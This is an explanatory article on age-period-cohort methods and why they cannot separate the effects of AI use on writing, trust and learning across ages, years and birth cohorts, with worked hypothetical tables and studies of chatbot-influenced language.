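# Separating age, period and cohort effects in studies of how AI use affects people and society

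## Age, period and cohort effects, and why AI raises the question

Age-period-cohort analysis is a set of methods used in sociology, demography and epidemiology to explain why an outcome differs between people of different ages or between one year and another. The outcome can be anything researchers measure repeatedly, such as a death rate, a vocabulary score or the share of people who trust a news source. Researchers consider three kinds of explanation. An *age effect* is a difference that comes with growing older or reaching a life stage, regardless of the year or generation. A *period effect* is a change that affects people of all ages in the same calendar years, such as one caused by a financial crash. A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between birth cohorts, which are groups of people born in a given year or span of years. It is usually attributed to something in their early lives.

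Age, period and cohort effects could all be present at once in data on generative AI, software that writes text or makes pictures on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT reached a mass public from late 2022. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) that use has since risen at every age but remains far more common among adults under 50. Many of the younger users are pupils and students with essays to write, and the youngest are meeting chatbots while still learning to write. The British survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) offers its results as a baseline for later comparison and stresses how little is yet understood about how long-term use affects learning, thinking and social relationships. That baseline will be useful only if researchers can interpret later changes from it.

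### Homework, company and trust

In 2025, EU Kids Online surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries and interviewed 244 teenagers for *European Children's Use and Understanding of Generative AI* (2026). Some reported handing their homework to AI entirely and pasting in the result. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl does this in 2026. On an age explanation, she does it because she is a pupil with homework she did not choose, and she will stop when she leaves school. On a period explanation, she does it because in 2026 the tools are cheap and good, her school has no settled rules for them, and her father does the same with his reports. On a cohort explanation, she does it because she was eleven when chatbots appeared and never got used to drafting a page alone, and she will still use one at forty. A low score on a test of writing without help could be explained in the same three ways.

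Some children also described turning to chatbots when they were lonely or worried. In the Czech Republic, the research team IRTIS found that 22% of children and adolescents had used AI to talk about their worries. This may be an age effect, since adolescents in any decade quarrel with their friends. It may be a period effect, if companies are building companions into apps that people of all ages use. Or it may be a cohort effect, if people who first confided in a chatbot at thirteen go on to have different friendships for life.

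EU Kids Online found that some children considered AI more reliable than Wikipedia, and noted that younger children and those with weaker critical skills may be more inclined to believe what it produces. Younger children's trust may fade as they grow up and get more schooling, which would be an age effect. It could also persist because they encountered chatbots earlier in life, as a nine-year-old in 2025 did compared with a sixteen-year-old, which would be a cohort effect. A single survey cannot distinguish between the two. A period effect would change trust across age groups, for example if a notorious AI failure lowered it among both children and grandparents.

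### The same gap twenty years later

The explanations imply different changes over time. In a hypothetical 2026 survey of people at four ages, the share who say they hand most of their writing to a chatbot falls from 40% at age 15 to 10% at age 45.

| Age | 2026 | 2046, if the gap is an age effect | 2046, if the gap is a cohort effect | 2046, if the gap is an age effect and a period effect takes off 10 points |
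|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 25 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 35 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 45 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 15% |

If the gap is an age effect, the girl of fifteen answers at thirty-five as people of thirty-five did in 2026. A new class has taken her place and the average has not moved. Schools have a standing problem, but society does not have a growing one. If the gap is a cohort effect, she has kept the habit, and the average has climbed by half although nobody in the table has changed. The people born in 1981 and 1991 have moved out of these ages and people with the newer habit have moved in. (The column assumes that children born after 2011 resemble her.)

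A period effect cannot by itself produce the gap between fifteen-year-olds and forty-five-year-olds in 2026, because it shifts the figures for every age in that year. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which a steep price rise or a strict law cuts the habit at every age. A later price cut could bring it back. Some period effects persist, and Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, gives the example of medical progress that helps people of all ages live longer. Whether or not it lasts, a period effect does not fade because people grow older, and it can spread without older people dying first.

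A cohort effect can last for decades, as American elections show. Women throughout the United States gained the vote in 1920. *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (Smith, 2020) describes a study by Firebaugh and Chen of national elections between 1952 and 1988. The longer a woman had lived without the right to vote, the less likely she was to vote compared with men of her generation. Women too young in 1920 to have noticed their exclusion voted as often as men did, so the gap closed only as the older women left the electorate.

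### The Lexis table and the types of survey

Demographers track age, period and cohort with a Lexis table, named after the German statistician Wilhelm Lexis. Its rows are age groups and its columns are survey years. In practice, each cell would hold an average score or a percentage, but here it holds the birth year of the people in it.

| Age | 2026 | 2036 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | **2011** | 2021 | 2031 |
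| 25 | 2001 | **2011** | 2021 |
| 35 | 1991 | 2001 | **2011** |
| 45 | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 |

The bold diagonal shows the cohort born in 2011. Each column compares people of different ages at one date, and each row compares people of the same age at different dates.

Each type of survey fills a different part of the table. A *cross-section* covers people of different ages at one date and fills one column. A *repeated cross-section* fills several columns, with new people each time. For example, the nine-year-olds in the 2018 EU Kids Online survey and the sixteen-year-olds in the 2025 survey belong to the same cohort but are different children. The first survey in that series was in 2010. A *panel* follows the same people over time. It may cover many cohorts, as the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing does, or follow a single cohort down its diagonal, as each of the British studies of people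 born in 1946 and 1970 does.

A panel can detect individual changes that cancel out in a repeated cross-section. If half the population trusts AI in 2026 and half does in 2030, a repeated cross-section shows no change. A panel can show whether the same people trust AI in both years, or whether millions lost their trust while as many others gained it.

None of these designs removes the basic difficulty, which is that age always equals the survey year minus the birth year. In a cross-section, the older people were also born earlier. When a study follows one cohort, its members get older only as the calendar year advances. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, call it a mistake to think that cross-sections or panels are immune to this problem.

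### Life stages and generation labels

The rows of a Lexis table record age in years, which is only a rough guide to *life stage*, meaning a person's position in schooling, work, family or retirement. One seventeen-year-old may be a pupil with essays to hand over to a chatbot, while another is an apprentice with none. A woman who goes back to university at forty has essays to write again. If people use chatbots for homework because they are pupils, raising the school-leaving age would extend this use to older teenagers without any change in how people mature. Slower recall in old age is also an age effect, but changing the school system would not alter it.

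The diagonals represent birth cohorts, which are not the same as generations such as "Gen Z" or "Millennials". *Gen Z and AI* repeats the common view that members of Gen Z were the first to reach adulthood wholly in the age of generative AI. It then lists three definitions of Gen Z, as people born from 1995 to 2009 (McCrindle Research), 1996 to 2010 (McKinsey) or 1997 to 2012 (Pew). These dates do not fit the claim, because someone born in 1997 was about twenty-five when ChatGPT came out and may have finished a degree without it. Someone born in 2012 was about ten, and an average over all of Gen Z would mix these two experiences. Bell argues more generally that the start and end points of such groupings often have little justification, at least for any particular outcome. Single birth years or narrow bands are safer for studying AI.

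People born within a few years of each other may have little in common. The sociologist Karl Mannheim explained why in a 1920s essay, published in English as *The Sociological Problem of Generations*. He argued that each generation comes into "fresh contact" with the culture it inherits, and that its first impressions form a natural view of the world against which it measures everything later. He thought people start to really question things at about seventeen. But a shared birth date only makes a shared outlook possible. Around 1800, young peasants in remote districts were untouched by the upheavals that moved town youth of the same age, until the wars against Napoleon drew them in. People affected by the same events may also respond in opposite ways, as the romantic conservatives and the liberals of that time did. Mannheim called such camps separate "generation units". A fifteen-year-old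 who uses a chatbot daily and a classmate who refuses to, for fear of losing skills, could belong to different units of the same generation.

### From tuberculosis to social change

German demographers were drawing diagrams of deaths by age and date in the 1860s. The American epidemiologist Wade Hampton Frost was not the first to use cohort analysis, but his posthumous paper, *The Age Selection of Mortality From Tuberculosis in Successive Decades* (Frost, 1939), drew attention to it, as Comstock (2001) notes in *Cohort analysis*. In Massachusetts in 1930, tuberculosis killed 81 of every 100,000 men in their twenties and 127 of every 100,000 in their fifties, which makes it look like a disease of later life. Frost traced the older men back through earlier decades and found that their death rate had been much higher when they were young, so the 1930 peak was what remained of that higher rate.

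Textbooks still use this example, but the cohort interpretation may be wrong. A later reanalysis, *Year of Birth Effects in the Historical Decline of Tuberculosis Mortality*, found that where the records cover the start of the decline, it began in many age groups at the same time, as one would expect from a period effect. It also found that women showed little sign of the supposed cohort pattern. The paper describes two earlier attempts to model the Massachusetts deaths, which started from different assumptions. Sacher found a steady decline by period, while Mason and Smith found strong cohort effects and negligible period effects.

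Sociologists took up the idea after the demographer Norman Ryder published *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted 1985). Ryder described a "demographic metabolism", in which a society renews itself as people are born and die. In *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (2023), Fosse and Winship write that the most important consequence is that a society can change without any individual in it changing. Ryder preferred to compare the careers of successive cohorts, and thought dividing an outcome into separate age, period and cohort shares was a waste of time.

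In an encyclopedia article, *Cohort Analysis* (1968), Ryder also wrote that technological change relies less on retraining older cohorts than on recruiting new ones. Chatbots have spread differently so far. Use rose at every age between 2024 and 2026, and two years is far too short for one generation to replace another. The effects of use could still emerge through new cohorts, as Ryder described, if they depend on whether a person learned to write before or after chatbots arrived.

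### What the three variables stand for

Age, year and birth date are not causes. Bell points out that the deaths of the Second World War were caused by the war, not by anything intrinsic to those years. Fosse and Winship add that no intervention could change a person's birth year while keeping both their age and the current date the same. They quote the sociologist Clifford Clogg, who called the age-period-cohort framework "an accounting scheme", a way of sorting differences before explaining them.

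Their example is vocabulary. The age effect comes from exposure and biology, since scores tend to rise in youth as people meet new words and may fall in old age as memory and other basic faculties weaken. Radio, television and the internet have reduced reading, which would lower scores in particular periods. The expansion of higher education from one cohort to the next probably did the most to raise scores.

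The same caution applies even more strongly to AI because so much else happened in the same years. People born in 2011 met chatbots at eleven, but they also lived through Covid-19 school closures at nine and grew up with smartphones. If that cohort writes worse at thirty than its predecessors did, researchers will not be able to tell from birth year alone which of these was responsible. Similarly, an effect linked to the year 2026 could reflect the quality and price of AI tools, the state of the economy or whatever was in the news.

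Knowing what caused a change is also not enough to tell which type of effect it is. Bell notes that a medical advance can produce a period effect if it helps everyone at once, a cohort effect if it mainly helps people in their formative years, or both. The arrival of chatbots could likewise have changed how adults of every age wrote emails in 2023, but permanently changed the writing only of people who were learning to write at the time.

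## Why the three trends cannot be separated by data alone

Most age-period-cohort analysis starts from a model in which the three effects simply add up:

outcome = constant + age effect + period effect + cohort effect + error

The outcome might be one person's score on a trust scale. The constant is an overall average. The age effect depends only on the person's age, the period effect only on the survey year, and the cohort effect only on the birth year. The error covers everything specific to that person or interview. Each age, survey year and birth year can have its own value, so the effects need not be smooth.

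Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, split each effect into two parts. The *slope* is its straight-line part, in points of the outcome per year. The *curvature* is whatever departs from that line, such as a bend or a jump. They write the slopes as α (alpha) for age, π (pi) for period and γ (gamma) for cohort. If the people in a survey are aged 20 to 80, so that the middle age is 50, the age effect at 60 is α × (60 − 50) plus the curvature at 60. Period and cohort effects split in the same way, which gives:

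outcome = constant + α × age + π × period + γ × cohort + the three curvatures + error

Here age, period and cohort count the years above or below the middle of their range.

### The shift that changes nothing

A person's birth year is the survey year minus their age, or cohort = period − age. Now take any number v, add it to the age slope and the cohort slope, and subtract it from the period slope. The prediction for each person changes by

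v × age − v × period + v × cohort = v × (age − period + cohort)

The bracket is zero for everyone. For a forty-year-old born in 2006 and surveyed in 2046, it is 40 − 2046 + 2006 = 0. It is still zero if age, survey year and birth year are each counted from the middle of their range, because the midpoints obey the same rule. So v can be a tenth of a point or a thousand points without changing any prediction. The calculation does not involve the curvatures. Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, derives the same result and notes that the nonlinear parts are easy to separate.

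The data do determine something about the slopes. Since period = age + cohort, the straight-line part of the model becomes

α × age + π × (age + cohort) + γ × cohort = (α + π) × age + (π + γ) × cohort

Only two numbers are left to estimate, α + π and π + γ. Subtracting the second from the first gives α − γ. Adding v to α and subtracting v from π does not change their sum, so the sum can be estimated but α and π cannot be estimated separately.

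The sum α + π is the yearly change as people born in the same year grow older. π + γ is the yearly change at a fixed age, for example from last year's thirty-year-olds to this year's. α − γ is the difference within one survey year between people a year apart in age. Each common survey comparison estimates one of these three quantities, none of which is a pure age, period or cohort slope.

### Three accounts of falling trust

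Suppose a series of surveys asks how much people trust others, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages below are invented, and they follow straight lines to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Age | 2026 | 2036 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **50** | 45 | 40 |
| 30 | 52 | **47** | 42 |
| 40 | 54 | 49 | **44** |
| 50 | 56 | 51 | 46 |

The scores of people born in 2006, shown on the bold diagonal, fall by 3 points a decade, so α + π = −0.3 points a year. The score falls by 5 points a decade along any row, so π + γ = −0.5. It rises by 2 points for every ten years of age down any column, so α − γ = 0.2.

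The table below gives three sets of slopes that each reproduce every cell. The right-hand columns show how each set accounts for fifty-year-olds in 2036 scoring one point more than twenty-year-olds in 2026. The fifty-year-olds are 30 years older, answered 10 years later and were born 20 years earlier.

| Account | α | π | γ | 30 years older | 10 years later | Born 20 years earlier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
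| No period trend | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | −9 | 0 | +10 | +1 |
| No cohort trend | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | +6 | −5 | 0 | +1 |
| No age trend | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −3 | +4 | +1 |

If there is no period trend, people become less trusting as they age, and each birth cohort is half a point less trusting than the one born a year earlier. Average trust would then fall because less trusting young people replace more trusting old ones. Reversing the fall would mean looking at childhood and schooling, and the national average would take decades to recover.

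If there is no cohort trend, growing older makes people a little more trusting, and being born in 2020 rather than 1970 has no effect of its own on trust. But something else lowers trust by half a point a year for people of all ages, possibly the economy, the news or the spread of convincing fakes. If that cause went away, trust would stop falling at every age in the same year.

If there is no age trend, everyone loses 0.3 points a year because of a general cause, and each new cohort also starts 0.2 points below the last. Removing the general cause would slow the decline without ending it.

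A government that suspected that chatbots were damaging trust would act differently in each case. It might regulate products that everybody uses, or focus on how children first encounter them. The table of averages gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### The solution line

These three accounts are points on an infinite line. Fosse and Winship explain this geometrically. Each combination of the three slopes is a point in three-dimensional space, and before anyone collects data, the true combination could be anywhere in that space. Knowing α + π restricts it to one plane, and knowing π + γ restricts it to another. The planes intersect in a *solution line*, the set of all combinations of slopes that fit the data equally well. A third independent fact would add a third plane, and the three planes would meet at a single point.

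Because two numbers are enough to place the line, Fosse and Winship draw it on a flat graph with the period slope along the bottom, the age slope on the left and the cohort slope on the right. For the trust example it looks like this:

```
age slope α                                    cohort slope γ
  0.3 |   *                                            |  0.1
  0.2 |         C                                      |  0.0
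  0.1 |               *                                | -0.1
  0.0 |                     A                          | -0.2
 -0.1 |                           *                    | -0.3
 -0.2 |                                 *              | -0.4
 -0.3 |                                       P        | -0.5
 -0.4 |                                             *  | -0.6
        -0.6  -0.5  -0.4  -0.3  -0.2  -0.1   0.0   0.1
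                         period slope π
```

The letters mark the accounts with no age trend (A), no period trend (P) and no cohort trend (C). Each step to the right raises the period slope by 0.1 and lowers the other two by the same amount. Anyone who knows one slope for certain can read off the other two.

Even the direction of a trend can change along the line. At the upper left, later cohorts are more trusting than earlier ones, but a steep period decline hides this. Fannon and Nielsen (2018), in *Age-period cohort models*, give a numerical example in which slopes of 3, 0 and 1 for age, period and cohort fit the same data as well as slopes of 0, 3 and −2. The outcome rises from cohort to cohort with the first set of slopes and falls with the second.

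Some points on the line are more believable than others. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (Gelman, 2008), a comment on a new statistical method, compares the best-fitting solutions to a ridge that no analytical manipulation can evade. In its example about American party loyalty, support for the Democrats rises by one percentage point every calendar year, people become one point more Republican with every year of age, and each cohort is one point more Republican than the last. The three trends add up to zero, so a survey series would show no change. Gelman finds this combination politically implausible because it needs a national trend that the arrival of new cohorts exactly cancels. Such judgements can narrow the range of plausible solutions, but they come from knowledge of politics, not from the survey.

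### What the data can establish

Curvature can be recovered because v only adds or removes straight lines. Fannon and Nielsen show how to isolate it by comparing changes. Suppose that between 2017 and 2018 one group goes from age 17 to 18, while a group a year younger goes from 16 to 17. Subtracting the younger group's change from the older group's removes cohort effects, because each group stays in its own cohort, and the period effect, because both groups live through the same twelve months. The result is the difference between the effect of turning 18 and the effect of turning 17.

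The same method works for calendar years. Suppose that in the trust surveys, people who turned 31 between 2029 and 2030 lost 0.3 points, and people who turned 31 between 2030 and 2031 lost 2.3. Both groups aged from 30 to 31, so the extra loss of 2 points is due to the later year. This holds under all three accounts, which differ only in whether the yearly period change went from 0 to −2, from −0.3 to −2.3 or from −0.5 to −2.5.

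McKenzie (2006), in *Disentangling Age, Cohort and Time Effects in the Additive Model*, showed that researchers can estimate these second differences without assuming anything about the slopes, and used them to look for sudden breaks. For the Mexican peso crisis of 1995, he used a household survey that ran every two years and compared the change in consumption between 1994 and 1996 with the changes in the two years before and the two years after. Breaks can also appear across cohorts. Bell describes a study by Jones and colleagues of twentieth-century mortality in several countries, which found period effects around the two world wars and cohort effects linked to the 1919 influenza pandemic.

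Gradual curves need more care than breaks. Bell warns that a U-shaped departure from an unknown age trend could be a true U or a slight bend in a steep climb. This affects any claim about when an ability begins to decline, because the data show how sharply the curve bends but not the age at which it peaks. For example, unaided writing scores among people aged 20 to 80 might have an age curvature of −0.01 × (age − 50)² plus an unknown linear trend of α points a year. People would then write best at 50 if α is zero and at 70 if it is 0.4, and they would still be improving at 80 if it is 0.7.

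Every point on the solution line also gives the same fitted value for every cell, so measures of how well a model fits cannot help anyone choose between points. Straight-line forecasts agree for the same reason, and all three accounts of the trust data put twenty-year-olds at 35 in 2056. Fannon and Nielsen mention planning for school places and forecasting mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as tasks for which such models work well. A forecaster can do this work without knowing which trend is responsible, as long as the trends continue. The three accounts predict different outcomes only if one of the causes stops.

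### Why more data do not help

Statisticians distinguish uncertainty caused by too few observations from an *identification problem*, in which a quantity cannot be determined however large the dataset is. A larger trust survey would estimate α + π and π + γ more precisely. This would locate the solution line more precisely, but would not narrow down which point on it is correct. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, an article for psychologists, points out that the problem remains even when researchers observe an entire population. If a country tested every resident every year, each average in the Lexis table would be exact, but all three explanations would still fit the data.

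In *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, Zhang and Ma (2026) counted people who did not use the internet as excluded. Even with 217,641 observations from three national surveys, they could estimate only the sum of the linear age and period slopes and the sum of the linear period and cohort slopes. To go further, they had to add assumptions, including that exclusion rises with age.

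Following the same people does not separate the trends either. Because a panel's members age only as the calendar advances, a steady change in one cohort is still α + π. Adding more cohorts supplies only π + γ. Bell makes this point about combining the British birth cohort studies, which together cover many ages, years and birth dates, but the same equation still links the three. He can think of no way around it that is possible with current technology.

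Adding surveys from other years does not separate the trends either. Fannon and Nielsen give the example of savings. If older adults have more saved than younger adults in 2018, either savings grow with age or later cohorts are worse at saving. Surveys from every year since 2008 add a third possibility, that everyone is saving less as living costs outpace wages. More exact dates also do not help. Fannon and Nielsen cite work by Osmond and Gardner showing that the problem is the same whether researchers record two of the three dates or all of them.

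Panels add a problem of the same form, which researchers call *panel conditioning*. People who have taken a memory test four times may do better through practice, and people who have answered questions about chatbots may start to think about them differently. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, notes that a person's time in the panel equals the current date minus the date of entry, plus one, so it is tied to the calendar date just as age is. He proves that a panel that adds new members at every wave, and follows them for long enough, can recover bends in the conditioning effect but never its straight-line part. If new members join only at every fourth wave, patterns that repeat every four waves can't be recovered either.

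### Bends after an AI release

Researchers can therefore learn more from a sudden change soon after a major AI release than from a steady trend. If AI reduced trust by a tenth of a point a year throughout a survey series, the loss would be part of π, and an analyst could reassign it to age and cohort without worsening the fit. The analyst could not do this with a drop of 2 points in one year. But the drop is visible only if the series has measurements from before and after it. A study that began in 2026 has no data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Slow adoption can also spread an effect over so many years that it looks like a straight line.

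The method also assumes that a period effect is the same at every age. Fannon and Nielsen note that a crisis that hit some cohorts harder than others would need an extra term in the model. AI may well need one too, since a chatbot that does homework affects students most. Fosse and Winship caution that adding each such interaction makes the identification problem worse.

Writing provides some of the best dated evidence so far, and changes in it do not always come when expected. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) analysed 146,132 press releases from members of the US Congress. The density of em-dashes rose slightly from 0.0997 in 2021 to 0.1157 in 2024, then rose sharply to 0.2167 in 2025. It did not jump at the date the study used for the start of the language-model era. The late rise would fit a delay while congressional offices adopted language models. But a new Congress also convened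 in January 2025, with new members and press staff, so the timing alone does not establish the cause.

Changes can also appear at dates when AI could not have caused them. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (Brogly and McElroy, 2025) tested 175 features of style in 451 million headlines and links. After the release of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, 91 features showed a sustained change, but they had also changed after earlier models appeared. One of those models was Gopher, which the public could never use. Only 13 features changed after ChatGPT or Copilot but not after GPT-3 or Gopher, the two models chosen as controls. If the researchers had looked only at ChatGPT's release date, they would have attributed to it many changes that were happening anyway.

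How a change develops over time also matters. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compared four collections of scientific abstracts with projections from before language models were widely available. Some features of the prose kept changing faster than before, while others rose temporarily or reversed. A temporary rise might be a fashion, or it might end because writers learn to edit out signs of AI.

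Researchers need evidence besides timing to show convincingly that AI caused a change. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) offers several kinds. The study covered 824,634 podcast episodes, screened for unscripted talk, where speakers cannot paste in a chatbot's text. It compared each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often with a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison between 13 and 18 months after the release. Across 3,535 words, those most characteristic of ChatGPT tended to gain most. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false, earlier release date, they found no such acceleration.

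They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Because the chatbot's word was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that talking to a chatbot can change a person's vocabulary, at least for a few minutes. Together with the podcast data, it makes AI a likely cause of the jump in 2023 and 2024. "Delve" has since fallen below its expected level in those podcasts, so that change was not permanent. Podcast recordings also do not usually come with the speakers' ages, so we cannot tell whether the rise was equally strong among younger and older hosts or occurred in only one group.

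## Deciding which question about AI use to answer

Researchers studying AI and writing can ask how writing scores change with age, calendar year and birth cohort, or how the *effect of AI use* on those scores changes with them. That effect is the difference between a person's score with a given use of AI and the score they would have had without it. The scores and the effect of AI use can change in opposite directions. Scores may fall from one generation to the next for reasons unrelated to AI, or rise while AI does growing damage.

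### Scores and the effect of AI on them

Suppose that in 2026 and again in 2036, researchers recruit thousands of 15-year-olds and 25-year-olds. They randomly assign each person either to use a chatbot for all their writing for a year or to write without one. Everyone complies, and at the end of the year they all take the same writing test unaided.

| Year | Age | Average without AI | Average with AI | Effect of AI use |
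|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| 2026 | 25 | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| 2036 | 15 | 64 | 59 | −5 |
| 2036 | 25 | 74 | 71 | −3 |

Between the two experiments, AI users' scores rise by 3 points at each age, while the scores of people without AI rise by 4. The loss from using AI therefore grows by one point, even though users' scores alone would suggest progress.

A national average also depends on how many people use AI. If a quarter of fifteen-year-olds used AI this way in 2026 and three-quarters did in 2036, the average for all fifteen-year-olds would rise from 59 to 60.25, while the loss due to AI would grow from 1 point to 3.75. Most of that growth comes from the spread of AI, because AI would lower the 2036 average by 3 points even if the loss per user had stayed at 4 points. This assumes that non-users lose nothing when their classmates use AI, which would be wrong if teachers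 responded by setting everyone less writing.

Research on earlier technology has addressed the second kind of question. *There Is No Evidence That Associations Between Adolescents' Digital Technology Engagement …*, a paper in *Clinical Psychological Science*, used three nationally representative samples to examine whether the link between technology use and mental health had changed, rather than whether mental health had. Over a decade, technology use became less strongly associated with depression, while social media use became more strongly associated with emotional problems. Five other associations did not change. These associations may not be effects of technology use, since unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones. Adolescents surveyed in different years also belong to different cohorts, so a link could grow stronger because apps became more harmful or because a later generation was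 more sensitive to them.

Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, asked how the link between social media use and life satisfaction varies with age. They analysed yearly answers from 17,409 people in Britain aged 10 to 21, collected between 2011 and 2018. Using social media more than expected predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. A steady trend across birth cohorts could not produce this pattern by itself, because a straight line cannot dip at two separate ages. The links were small, and they can be interpreted as effects of social media use only if nothing else that changed over time influenced both use and life satisfaction.

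### Two readings of perfect experiments

Each figure in the last column of the table is trustworthy because AI use was randomly assigned. The two groups in a row differ only in their use of AI, so age, year and birth cohort cannot explain the gap between them. But experimenters cannot assign age or birth year, and people in different rows differ in at least two of age, year and birth cohort.

The additive model applies separately to scores without AI, with age, period and cohort slopes α₀, π₀ and γ₀, and to scores with AI, with slopes α₁, π₁ and γ₁. The effect of AI use then has slopes α₁ − α₀, π₁ − π₀ and γ₁ − γ₀. These slopes have their own solution line, for the same reason as before. Fosse and Winship warn that interactions make the identification problem worse. This is a simple case, because there is now one unknown number v for scores without AI and another for the effect.

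From here on, α, π and γ are the slopes of the effect. The effect is a loss, so a negative slope means the harm is growing. People born in 2011 lose 4 points at age 15 and 3 at age 25, so α + π = 0.1 points a year. At a fixed age, the loss grows by 1 point in ten years, so π + γ = −0.1. At least two very different interpretations fit these figures, each starting from the loss of 4 points at age 15 in 2026.

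| Reading | α, π, γ | Age 25 in 2026 | Age 15 in 2036 | Age 25 in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The young are more vulnerable, and AI is becoming more harmful | 0.2, −0.1, 0 | −4 + 2 = −2 | −4 − 1 = −5 | −4 + 2 − 1 = −3 |
| Later-born people are more affected for life, and AI is becoming less harmful | 0, 0.1, −0.2 | −4 + 2 = −2 | −4 + 1 − 2 = −5 | −4 + 1 = −3 |

On the first reading, fifteen-year-olds lose more because of their age and will become less vulnerable as they grow up, while something about AI, or how people use it, is getting worse. If so, a government might shield teenagers and press companies to change their products.

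On the second reading, shielding people until they are older does not in itself reduce their loss. Someone born in 2011 loses 2 points more than someone born in 2001, and that gap will remain when they are fifty. The government would want to know what had changed in childhood between those cohorts, and might offer the later cohort help as adults. It would have little reason to hold back newer products.

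Suppose an education ministry is considering whether to lock schools into the 2026 version of a chatbot, and that the period trend comes entirely from changes in the chatbot. On the first reading, locking in that version would mean that fifteen-year-olds in 2036 lose 4 points instead of 5. On the second, they would lose 6, because they would miss ten years of improvement. The ministry could not learn which result to expect by running larger experiments of the same kind.

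Some decisions do not depend on the choice of reading. A father might ask whether his daughter, born in 2011, would lose less from a year of chatbot use at 25 than at 15. Under both readings, she would lose 3 points at 25 and 4 points at 15.

The definition of a cohort effect can also hide the disagreement. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, define it as the degree to which a period change affects people of different ages differently. They take this from Ryder, who expected cohorts to diverge when social change matters more at some ages than at others. Under their definition, a cohort's difference can also grow or fade over life, whereas the additive model keeps it constant. The invented results contain no cohort effect in this sense, because the loss grew by one point at both ages. That rules out the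 second reading by definition, but the ministry has no new evidence about what would happen if it froze the chatbot.

### Adoption date, time since adoption and age at first use

Everyone in the invented experiments used AI for the same length of time. Elsewhere people start at different times, which adds an *adoption date*, the date on which a person first used AI regularly. A user then has three dates that can vary freely (birth, adoption and observation), and three durations follow from them:

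- age = observation date − birth date
- time since adoption = observation date − adoption date
- age at first use = adoption date − birth date

*A unified framework of demographic time* (Riffe, Schöley and Villavicencio, 2017) shows that any three dated events produce six measures of time in this way, three of them redundant. One of its examples, from Lexis, uses the dates of birth, marriage and separation. These fix a person's age at marriage, age at separation and length of marriage. A fourth date, such as the day someone gave up AI, would raise the total to ten, six of them redundant.

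Each of the new measures could matter. *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues for considering age at first use because adults who hand a task to AI usually have the skill already, while a child who does so may never develop it. Time since adoption would matter if skills weaken through disuse, or if people gradually learn to use AI well. Adoption date would matter if people who began with the chatbots of 2023 formed different habits from those who began with later ones. Early adopters may also have differed from later adopters before they started using AI.

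Let δ (delta) be the slope for adoption date, τ (tau) for time since adoption and φ (phi) for age at first use. Replacing each duration with the two dates behind it turns the straight-line part of the effect into

(α + π + τ) × observation date + (γ − α − φ) × birth date + (δ − τ + φ) × adoption date

So there are six candidate slopes and only three recoverable combinations:

- α + π + τ is the yearly change in the effect as researchers follow the same user.
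- γ − α − φ compares two people who started on the same date and took the test on the same day, one of them born a year later.
- δ − τ + φ compares two people born on the same date and tested on the same day, one of whom started a year later.

With age, period and cohort alone, one correct assumption about a slope settled the other two. Here it takes three independent ones.

Two girls born in 2011 are tested in 2026. One started using AI in 2023, at twelve, and the other in 2025, at fourteen. If AI has lowered the first girl's score by 2 points more than the second girl's, the reason could be that she started younger, that she has used AI for three years instead of one, or that she started with a cruder chatbot. The researchers could test the second girl again in 2028, when she too will have used AI for three years. But she will then be seventeen, and the chatbots will have changed.

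People who never use AI can help with part of this problem. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021), an econometrics paper about people or places that adopt something at different times, proves that without such a group, a straight-line trend in time since adoption cannot be distinguished from a combination of calendar time and adoption date. In its example, two units start treatment at different times, and both their outcomes grow in a straight line. The growth could be an effect of the treatment that builds up over time or a trend that would have happened without it.

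If non-users correctly show what would have happened to users without AI, researchers can estimate the effect for each group of adopters in each year, but they still cannot tell why the effect changes. As *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) points out, each group of adopters reaches a given length of treatment only once. People who started in 2024, for example, reach three years of use only in 2027. The table gives invented effects for people born in 2011.

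| Started using AI | Effect in 2025 | Effect in 2026 | Effect in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2025 | | −1 | −2 |
| 2026 | | | −1 |

Each year of use may lower a user's score by a point (τ = −1), in which case long-standing users should cut down. Alternatively, AI may become a point more harmful every calendar year (π = −1), while people who start a year older lose a point less (φ = 1). In that case, length of use does no harm, and the remedies are better products and a later start.

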